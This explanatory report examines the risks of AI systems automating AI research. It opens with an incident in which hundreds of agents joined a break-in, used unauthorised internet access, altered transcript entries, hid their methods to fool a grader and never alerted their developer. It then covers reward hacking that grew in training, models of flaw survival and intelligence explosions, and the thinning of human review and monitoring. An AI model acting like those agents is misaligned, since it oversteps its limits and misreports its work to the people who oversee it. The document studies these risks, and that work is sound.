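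The roughly 1,200 agents on the makeshift message board were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

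As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group find a way to cheat the test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

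The test encouraged cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents seldom gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or grading code, had become more common as the run went on. The training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July. If it did, the incident is a real example of reward hacking that grew in training and later became much more serious.

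Most of the agents had already obtained correct answers through a shortcut, but they believed the grader would inspect their methods and reject the answers. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get around the inspection they expected. OpenAI's grader didn't check methods, so if the agents had submitted their answers, it would have accepted them and OpenAI would have recorded the cheating as skill. In training, a grader with the same gap would have rewarded the cheating.

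The agents' behavior looks more like reward hacking on a very large scale than like scheming against OpenAI. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained altered entries, and many agents looked for ways to hide how they had got their answers. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about this was always aimed at fooling the automated grader, not people. The agents also wrote down their intentions in reasoning that the investigators could later read.

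Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the break-in the next day. OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem weeks earlier, because one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July were not the people who had seen this activity, and they did not understand its significance. They had the affected service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed.

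The incident doesn't show that all AI agents behave this way. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, many of the tasks may have been impossible, and most of the agents it launched never joined the board. But the incident was not unique. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Faked results would be a particular problem in AI research, where results determine what goes into the next model.

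### How long a flaw survives

Suppose review catches and removes a given flaw with probability h in each generation of models, and the flaw passes to the next generation whenever review misses it. If the reviews are independent, the chance that the flaw survives n generations is (1 − h)^n.

| Chance that review catches the flaw in each generation (h) | Chance that it survives five generations |
|---|---|
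| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0 | 100% |

On these figures, even a reviewer who misses the flaw half the time will almost certainly remove it within five generations. If people stop reviewing and nothing replaces them, the flaw will remain permanently.

The 3% figure is too optimistic, though, because reviews are not independent. If one review misses a flaw, perhaps because the tests don't cover it or because it looks like normal behaviour, the next review will probably miss it for the same reason.

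Suppose that half of all flaws are obvious and review catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and review catches only 10%. The average catch rate is still 50%, but about 30% of flaws now survive five generations, ten times as many as before. After one round of review, nine in ten of the remaining flaws are subtle, so the catch rate falls from 50% to 18% in the next round. In the extreme case, where review catches every obvious flaw and no subtle ones, half of all flaws survive any number of generations.

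Misses are especially likely to repeat when AI systems review one another. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident ran a similar risk. Wijk and colleagues had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

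The calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that a flaw always reaches the next generation unless review catches it. Some flaws will fade as developers change their data and methods. Even with no review, a flaw with an 80% chance of reaching each new generation would survive five generations only 33% of the time. Reward hacking is less likely to fade this way, because the high scores it earns help to preserve it.

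*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) examines how this kind of pressure from tests affects a simulated population of models. The models share training data, design features and training goals with later ones, much as organisms share genes. No single safeguard stopped deceptive traits from becoming permanent unless it also greatly reduced the models' performance. Combining more capable evaluators with tests that changed over time worked best. The simulation simplifies how models hold beliefs and reproduce, but the benefit of changing tests is plausible because they are less likely to miss the same flaw every time.

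A human reviewer can help for the same reason, even if she is not very good. If an AI reviewer has a 10% chance of catching a subtle flaw in each generation, the flaw has a 59% chance of surviving five generations. Adding a person who catches it 30% of the time, and whose misses are independent of the AI reviewer's, lowers the chance of survival to about 10%. If she approves whatever the AI reviewer has passed, the chance stays at 59%.

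## Why the speed of self-improvement depends on whether people are needed

A human reviewer catches flaws but also takes time. She hardly slows the research if most of it can continue without her, but if everything has to wait for her, her working hours limit how fast AI can improve, however fast the AI systems are. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion therefore depend heavily on the last few tasks that still need a person.

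### The ceiling on uplift

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 80 days of that work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but people still need 20 days for the rest. The project now takes 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster rather than ten.

In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, and every step has to wait for the one before it, the whole project runs this many times faster:

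1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computers with many processors. If f is 0.9 and AI does its part instantly, ten of the 100 days remain and the project runs ten times faster. Better AI can't speed it up further while people still have ten days of work to do.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (f) | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
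|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |

A ceiling on the speed-up doesn't make uplift safe. At ten times today's pace, a decade of AI progress would take a year, which would already count as an intelligence explosion. METR's measurements at Anthropic concern this kind of limited speed-up, since people there still direct the research.

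The formula assumes that the human work stays the same size and that everything else waits for it, which is often false. A researcher can read last week's results while this week's experiments run. If she used to pick the best five of a hundred ideas because experiments were expensive, AI may test all hundred, so nobody has to choose. She could also stop reading most of the results, which raises the limit on the speedup but removes the human judgment that made this uplift rather than autonomous research. The limit can also fall, because faster AI systems produce more code and results for her to check.

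In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), needing people for a small share of research tasks can limit research tightly or hardly at all. The difference depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one kind of task can make up for less of another. At zero, research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. If people must do 10% of the tasks, research effort is then limited to ten times what people could do alone, as in Amdahl's law. At 0.61, the baseline Tadepalli adopts from an earlier economic model, the limit is about 370 times, provided AI labour is unlimited.

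### When AI supplies all the research labour

Under full automation, the research workforce can grow without anyone being hired. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns, and they go on to improve the software again. Chan, Winter and colleagues analyse this loop with a standard economic model of innovation, which amounts to:

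g = θL^λA^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, g is its growth rate, L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding labour speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. At β = 1, the growth rate halves when the software becomes twice as good, if the amount of labour stays the same.

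While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company hires. Once AI does all of it, L is proportional to A, so L^λ grows in step with A^λ and the equation becomes:

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

Whether software progress speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement in the software speeds up the next one. If r is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

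The equation also gives a timetable. Since A grows at the rate g, and g changes as A to the power λ − β, g itself grows at the rate (λ − β)g. This means that 1/g falls in a straight line from its starting value, 1/g₀, over time t:

1/g = 1/g₀ − (λ − β)t

The pace has risen tenfold when 1/g has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. That happens at t = 0.9/((λ − β)g₀).

In the supplement to their paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues derive the same condition for acceleration. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill published in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. They also assume that software at first doubles in quality every 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the doubling time for training efficiency. With these figures, the formula above gives a tenfold pace after about 15 months. AI software would then improve as much in five weeks or so as it now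 does in a year. Chan, Winter and colleagues get about 17 months, or "about 1.5 years", because they count 4.5 months as the full length of the first doubling, although progress already speeds up during it.

They say this result holds only if AI already does all the research, r stays at its estimated level, and nothing else holds progress up. These conditions must last a long time, because the software has to become roughly 370 times better before progress is ten times faster. They also say that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI nears computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

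The timetable is more sensitive to assumptions than the condition r > 1. An average λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas other models, including Tadepalli's, assume that λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If r is unchanged, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 21 months instead of 15 when λ is 1, and three and a half years when λ is 0.5. With the original figures, the equation also predicts an infinite pace less than two months after the tenfold one, so it must become inaccurate before then.

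### Whether AI labour can outrun diminishing returns

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from past progress, measuring a field's research labour by the number of different authors publishing in it. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, and its 90% interval (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. But the intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and the remaining subfield (0.38 to 2.71) both extend below 1. Tadepalli lists an older estimate of 0.83, for computer chess, beside his own.

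An earlier paper, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, and finds that software has probably improved faster. It also concludes that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with no new chips.

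Past data may overstate the returns to software research, however, because computing power grew enormously over the same years. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that some software advances pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with plenty of computing power but fairly small ones without it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical record suggests. Other errors make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though even a thousand mediocre researchers may not match one brilliant one.

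*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites critics of recursive self-improvement, including the AI researcher François Chollet, who argue that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns will prevent AI from rapidly advancing beyond human understanding and control. Diminishing returns, which β already accounts for, would prevent this only if they were strong enough to outweigh the growth in AI labour. Present estimates of r are too uncertain to rule that out.

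Even with r below 1, full automation could produce a burst of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now. They divide the amount of text its chips can generate in a day by the amount an AI system writes to do a researcher's daily work, and assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. Adding so many researchers at once could make the pace jump, and it might then fade slowly. With the chess estimate of r = 0.83 and λ = 1, the pace would halve only after the software had improved about 30-fold.

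### Experiments that need chips

Whether millions of AI researchers would produce such a jump depends on how much computing power they have to run experiments that test their ideas. If every new idea needs a large experiment, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how AI companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company should respond by buying much more computing power per researcher if it can easily substitute one for the other, but not if it needs the two in fixed proportions. Their data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

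The answer depends on how computing power is measured. If it is measured as raw computation, labour substitutes well for it, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. AI researchers could then make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully, so a software-only explosion would remain possible.

But perhaps useful experiments have to grow as leading models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model each company could run, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. More efficient software wouldn't help either, because it reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size but allows for larger models in the same proportion. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software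 improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training each year. They warn that this assumption could make the result for large experiments "badly wrong". Chan, Winter and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones, and that better methods might let them predict more.

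If the supply of chips does limit the pace of research, a company gains little speed by removing its researchers, because they can read results while the next experiment waits for a free machine. That would weaken the argument that autonomy is dangerous because it is fast, but an unsupervised system could still pass on its flaws to the systems it builds.

### Running out of data

AI research could also run short of training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. And people may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are.

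Recent AI progress in mathematics and programming has depended less on human text, because models generate their own attempts and a program checks which ones succeed. Much of AI research allows the same approach, since an AI agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the score goes up. In biology, an agent may have to wait for slow or expensive laboratory work.

This could produce a lopsided explosion, in which AI becomes extremely good at AI research but improves much less elsewhere. For this reason, the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" from "broad" abilities. A system with narrow abilities would be less able to cause harm in the outside world, but the danger of inherited flaws would be just as great because the system would still be very good at AI research.

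### How long each generation takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more. At the tenfold pace in Chan, Winter and colleagues' calculation, software would double in quality about every two weeks, or nearly seven times during a three-month training run. Either each new model would have to be about a hundred times better than the last, or most of the progress would have to come from quicker improvements, such as repeated post-training of the same model.

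Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, so each gain feeds back into research at once. In reality, people or AI systems have to finish building the improved system before it can start work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) bases its analysis on this delay, using "generation time" for the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes.

Ord shows that this delay rules out an infinite pace unless generations keep getting shorter. If each generation takes at least a week, no more than 52 or 53 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so the total is finite, however large the individual steps are. Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. For example, if the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four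 years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink that far. Designing the next generation of chipmaking machines takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains from that are limited if the model itself stays the same. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related possibility that research can't be split among ever more researchers, because some problems have to be solved one after another.

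Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up while AI shortens generation times from human to machine speeds, then continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near some limit. He emphasises that growth can be faster than exponential without ever heading for infinity. His result corrects the mathematics of intelligence explosions but does less to reduce the danger, because people could lose control long before progress became infinitely fast.

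His analysis also shows that removing people would matter most after AI has shortened everything else, because only then is human review the main delay. Suppose each generation takes three months to train and people spend another month reviewing it. Removing the review makes the cycle only a third faster. If AI cuts training to three days and the review still takes a month, removing it makes the cycle about eleven times faster.

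Some sceptics point to delays outside AI companies. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that AI will help models improve, but argues that many barriers to their wider economic effects are structural and may not disappear as models get better. These barriers are a good reason to doubt that the economy would change very quickly, but they are less reassuring about loss of control, which could begin inside the company that built the system before the rest of the economy had adopted it.

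### Whether runaway growth needs full autonomy

The simple growth model starts with people already out of the process. More recent models cover the period before that, when people still do a shrinking share of the work.

In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips if AI's capability and efficiency both improve quickly enough. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it rises too slowly, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computing power. If it doesn't improve, a company only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both have to be above 1, much like r.

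Tadepalli had no public list of research tasks for measuring capability, so he used METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combined this trend with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests and calculated that each doubling removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people did 20% of the work at the start, they would do about 0.5% after four doublings.

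His central estimate is 3.45 for the capability return, well above 1, but only 1.07 for the efficiency return. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He states that this is not a 49% probability of an explosion. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of cases, which suggests that the shortage of AI labour may hold back self-improvement more than the need for people does.

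That last finding depends on treating longer tasks as harder. A researcher might take ten minutes to decide which result the next model should build on. Tadepalli's method would count this as work that AI can already do, though it may be one of the last judgments AI gets right. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether those computing needs would stop an explosion that its two conditions allow.

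*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models feedback loops outside software. Progress in one field of research can help others, as when better AI helps engineers design better chips and those chips run more AI. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough to do so. In one simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

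That simulation still removes people from software research. A more general finding, which does bear on partial automation, is that tasks AI can't yet do need not prevent explosive growth if automation of the other tasks advances fast enough. Chan, Winter and colleagues take this to mean that rapid automation of both software and hardware research could in principle be enough for such growth. They caution that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. Ord's point about generation times also applies to the singularity in the simulation, and even more to the hardware part, since companies need years to build chip factories.

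None of these models implies that a runaway has started. Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress as a network of causes and effects, and multiply the strengths of the links around each loop to see whether it sustains itself. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power, though they appear to be getting stronger. Naam also thinks the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues don't contradict Tadepalli, because they estimate how strong the feedback is now, while Tadepalli asks where recent trends would eventually lead.

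Cunningham and Whitfill, who is a co-author of the paper, call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They are least certain about the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms, which is the most important link for a software explosion. They write that progress might accelerate and then stall for lack of data, computing power or experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

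Runaway growth can therefore begin while people still work on AI research, but that doesn't mean they could keep a fixed role throughout. In Tadepalli's model, their share of the tasks falls towards zero, and if it stopped falling at 10%, the ceiling would stop rising too. Acceleration before full autonomy therefore depends on continued progress towards it.

### When people stay by choice

In these models, people lose tasks as AI becomes able to do them. A company or government could instead reserve a task for people permanently, even after AI could do it faster. If each new AI system had to undergo a two-week human review before it could help build the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year. Progress could then never become infinitely fast, by Ord's reasoning.

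Self-improvement could still be very fast even if people reviewed each generation, because limiting the number of generations doesn't limit how much changes in each one. AI systems might do so much research between reviews that every new model was far more capable than the one people had just understood. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. To keep the pace manageable, a rule would need to limit how much each model improves as well as how often new models appear.

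A human check also does little to slow research if AI systems can make progress without it. Suppose that people must approve every new training run but AI systems may freely improve existing models. Research will shift towards that work, and a smaller share of it will wait for people. The low elasticity in Tadepalli's model corresponds to a check on every route to progress. A check on only one route is closer to the case in which a 10% human share allows a 370-fold increase.

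The speed of autonomous research is a distinct danger only if people limit the pace of research. If computing power or training time sets the limit, AI-assisted human research and autonomous research will run at similar speeds, and any extra danger from autonomy must come from undetected flaws and lost human judgment. Speed supports the claim that autonomy is the larger source of risk overall only if removing people would speed up research much more than giving them AI help would.

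The better AI gets, the more speed a company loses by keeping people in the process. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster than people could, and people do the other 20%. The project then runs 3.6 times faster than it would with people alone. If AI also did the other 20% at ten times human speed, the whole project would run ten times faster, so removing people would speed it up by a further factor of about 2.8. If AI were a hundred times faster than people, the project would run 4.8 times faster with them and a hundred times faster without them, so removing them would speed it up by a factor of about 21.

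## How much human judgment remains when AI does most of the work

If waiting for people slows research, a company can regain the lost speed without dismissing anyone. It can keep every researcher and require the same sign-off at the end of each project, but let researchers read less before they sign. So when AI helps human researchers, whether people keep catching faults depends on how they spend their time, which job titles and sign-off rules don't reveal.

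### Presence, approval and understanding

Suppose the test score in the imaginary project on long programming jobs has risen by six points, but the AI system rewrote part of the test, and three of those points come from broken programs that now pass.

A researcher who is merely present gets the summary and could open the logs or stop the run, but she does neither, and the change goes into the next model. If the company also requires her approval, she looks at the graph, sees that the automatic checks succeeded, and signs, so the change still goes in. A researcher who understands the work knows what the test measures and roughly how much a change like this should help. A six-point gain looks too large to her, so she opens some of the programs that used to fail and finds that they still don't work.

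A company could truthfully say that a person was involved in each case, but no one could tell from the signature whether that person understood the result.

Bodkin and colleagues go slightly too far in calling approval without understanding meaningless. A required signature slows the research a little and makes somebody answerable for the result. In experiments from 1996 by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automated systems. But accountability helped in those experiments because it made people check, and a delay helps only if somebody uses it to look for faults. So approval is useful mainly when it leads someone to understand the work.

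Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations as a remedy, but they wouldn't expect researchers to know everything about a project. They would expect a thorough grasp of its design, the behaviour of its code and the process that produced it, as well as good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. Researchers wouldn't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the rest of the field can. A team could also divide the knowledge among its members, provided that each key aspect had a responsible person who understood it and could explain it without AI help.

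That standard is reasonable and not especially high, since a team that had written its own code and run its own experiments would normally meet it without trying.

### Where people still make the difference

Human judgment still matters a great deal in at least some research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers. (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference.) The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

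If we counted only engineering tasks, automation would be 100% in both cases, but the people who knew the question best found neither result good enough. Two cases are very few, and authors may judge work harshly when it departs from their own approach. Newer models may also do better.

The authors were unusually good judges because they had worked on the same questions themselves. A manager who had only assigned the question and read the agents' report would have had less to compare it with. The study shows how valuable human judgment can be when people have done the research, but not how long they could keep it after they stopped.

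OpenAI's own figures cover far more work. The company reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed without that help, which suggests that people contributed something the agents lacked.

The September figure includes only successful tasks, so it doesn't show what share of all tasks the agents complete without human help. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, misstates the figure when it reports that OpenAI's agents solve almost half of such tasks alone. If agents succeeded at 70 of 100 tasks, and people had intervened in just over half of those 70, the agents would have completed fewer than 35 of the 100 alone.

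An intervention doesn't prove understanding either. Bodkin and colleagues regard the intervention rate as the closest thing companies publish to a measure of comprehension, but point out that it doesn't distinguish a person who has understood the code from one who sees a bad output and tells the agent to try again. The second person can be quite useful but would not notice a fault that made the output look better.

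The trend will be even harder to interpret. The published intervention rate could fall next year because the agents have become more reliable, or because the researchers have stopped looking closely enough to see when they should step in.

### More work than anyone can read

Researchers may well be looking less closely at their agents' work. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI says that each of its researchers now directs an average of almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

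At the start of the year, then, a researcher directed about four hours of agent work in an eight-hour day. If she had spent the whole day checking that work, she would have had two hours for each hour of it. With 48 hours of agent work, she has ten minutes for each hour, a twelfth as much. Ten minutes may be plenty if the agent spent most of the hour waiting for an experiment to finish. But she also has to choose the tasks, write the instructions and talk to her colleagues, so the time she actually has for checking must be lower.

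Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this strain in leading open-source AI projects, comparing human review with evidence of AI use up to June 2026. The projects produced more code, while people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower still for code from automated fleet accounts, through which many AI agents submit code.

Comments per line are only a rough measure of attention. If a project quadruples its code and its reviewers write as many comments as before, the rate falls by three quarters even though no one is working less. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, and automated accounts may handle more of the routine changes that need little discussion. But if the number of faults grows with the amount of code, reviewers who spread the same attention over four times as many lines will miss more of them. The decline is harmless only if the code has become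 cleaner, which the comment rate can't show.

Some employees of AI companies describe something similar to the pattern in open-source projects, though the two settings may differ. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will" to truly own research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that there was no real choice but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read what the first had produced. He called this relatively recent and thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described realising, on days when everything broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

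This evidence comes from only three people, who may exaggerate in their posts how much their work has changed, and their employers benefit when AI looks impressive. But none of the statements flatters the person who made it, and roon's is useful because it gives a rough date for the change.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, gives a more systematic account in his *Steps of AI Adoption*, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. He places Anthropic on step 3, where automated reviews safeguard the process and people step in only when something seems wrong. He says the company is working towards step 4, where Claude starts most of the agents and people set the intent.

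Cherny's description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's ratings of its own research, which put most of the work at the level where a person directs the AI closely and makes the decisions. Both could be accurate if Cherny is mainly describing programming, the most automated part of the job, and the ratings average over all the work. If so, a company-wide average can hide that people have stopped reading the code, which is one of the places where a flaw can enter the next model.

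AI researchers have worried for a decade about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems whose work may be too good or too complicated for people to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work could overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. A researcher might be able to understand any one of the thousand changes her agents make in a week and still understand very little of what they did overall.

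Even reading every change might not be enough. Bodkin and colleagues cite work by Casserini and colleagues on "agentic entropy", a gradual drift in a system. Reviewers who compare one version of the code with the next don't see this drift, because each change looks sensible and nobody checks the combined effect.

### How supervisors lose the skill to supervise

A company with too little review could assign more people to it, but they would need to be good at reviewing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial machinery, explains why this is a problem. When a machine takes over a job, the operator still has to watch it and step in when it fails. Better automation can make this harder, because the operator's skills fade without practice. The machine also handles the routine cases, so the ones left to the operator tend to be unusual and difficult.

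The routine work of AI research is writing code, debugging it and trying to understand confusing results. Much of it is tedious, but it is also how researchers learn that a certain kind of training run always looks good for the first few hours, or that a sudden jump in a score usually means a mistake in the test.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a small part of this directly in randomised experiments. Software developers learned a programming library (a collection of ready-made code for a particular purpose) that was new to them, with or without AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and didn't make them significantly faster on average.

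The experiments assigned AI use at random, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than any of the researchers' statements. Reading and debugging code are also skills that a reviewer needs. But the experiments measured how people acquire a skill, and an expert with ten years of practice may not lose hers at the same rate, or at all. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less of them and were less mentally engaged, but writing essays is very different from doing AI research.

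If learning suffers more than existing skill, the loss will be slow to appear. Senior researchers at AI companies learned by doing the work themselves, and for some years they may keep spotting bad results, much as the researchers in Kirgis and colleagues' study did. Their replacements would be less able to do this. In the meantime, a company could reasonably report that its reviewers were still excellent even though it was no longer training new ones to that standard.

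This is worse in a field where methods change every few months. Even an experienced researcher has to keep learning how the latest systems are built, and with each new one she is in much the same position as the developers in the experiments.

### The oversight gap

Whether less reading and weaker skills matter depends on how much checking the research needs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight people achieve the "oversight gap". They don't estimate its size because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile. They examine how automating AI R&D changes both the oversight needed and the oversight achieved, and find some effects that widen the gap and others that narrow it.

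| | Effects that narrow the gap | Effects that widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight achieved | Researchers freed from routine work have more time to check. AI agents leave logs and written reasoning. AI tools can monitor other agents constantly, which people would not tolerate for themselves. | Companies may employ fewer researchers. Those who stay lose detailed knowledge of the code. Results become harder to follow, and haste makes people careless. |
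| Oversight needed | More capable systems may make fewer errors than people. | AI produces more code, experiments and decisions. It may also make more errors, for example through reward hacking. Faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. |

Chan and colleagues add that researchers may use their freed time to make AI more capable rather than for checking. This would speed up progress and further increase the need for oversight. OpenAI's figures suggest that a good deal of the time has gone into directing more agents.

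The gap can widen even when nearly everything gets better. Suppose a team produces 100 pieces of work a month, and 10% contain a serious fault. Reviewers check 60 at random and catch every fault in them. The other 40 go through unchecked, about four of them with a serious fault.

Now AI increases the output to 500 pieces and halves the fault rate to 5%. The reviewers have more free time and better tools, so they examine 150 pieces, two and a half times as many as before. But 350 pieces now go unexamined, and they contain about 18 faults. To bring that back to four, the fault rate would have to fall to just over 1%.

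Reviewers can do better by checking the riskiest work instead of a random sample. A grader that shapes the next model deserves more attention than a script that draws graphs. But someone has to understand the work to identify the riskiest parts. If an AI system sorts the work for the reviewers, they depend on its judgment about everything they don't see.

AI seems to be producing more work, and people seem to be giving each piece less attention, but the gap in the same calculation also depends on how many serious faults the work contains. Evidence on this is missing. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. They suggest that companies examine the defects they eventually found, and record who had reviewed the faulty work and how long each defect went unnoticed. This would help, although a company can only count defects that somebody has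 found. Bodkin and colleagues observe that none of the measures Anthropic and OpenAI have published so far covers what their staff understand.

So the gap has probably widened, at least for code, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much, and the companies may not be able to either.

### When AI does the checking

One way to close the gap is to have AI check AI's work, and companies have started doing this while people still run the research. The directors of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, wrote to the prime minister about AI-driven AI research. Their letter, which the government published on 30 November 2026, addressed the government's concern that control might not keep up with the technology (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

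The letter's main judgment, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, is that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute remains "highly uncertain" about this. The institute also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

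According to figures that ai-monitor takes from the letter, about 30,000 AI agents work on Anthropic's internal platform at the same time. An automated monitor flagged around 100,000 transcripts of their work, and people looked at about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The blog concludes that companies use AI to watch AI because no human could keep up with the amount of work.

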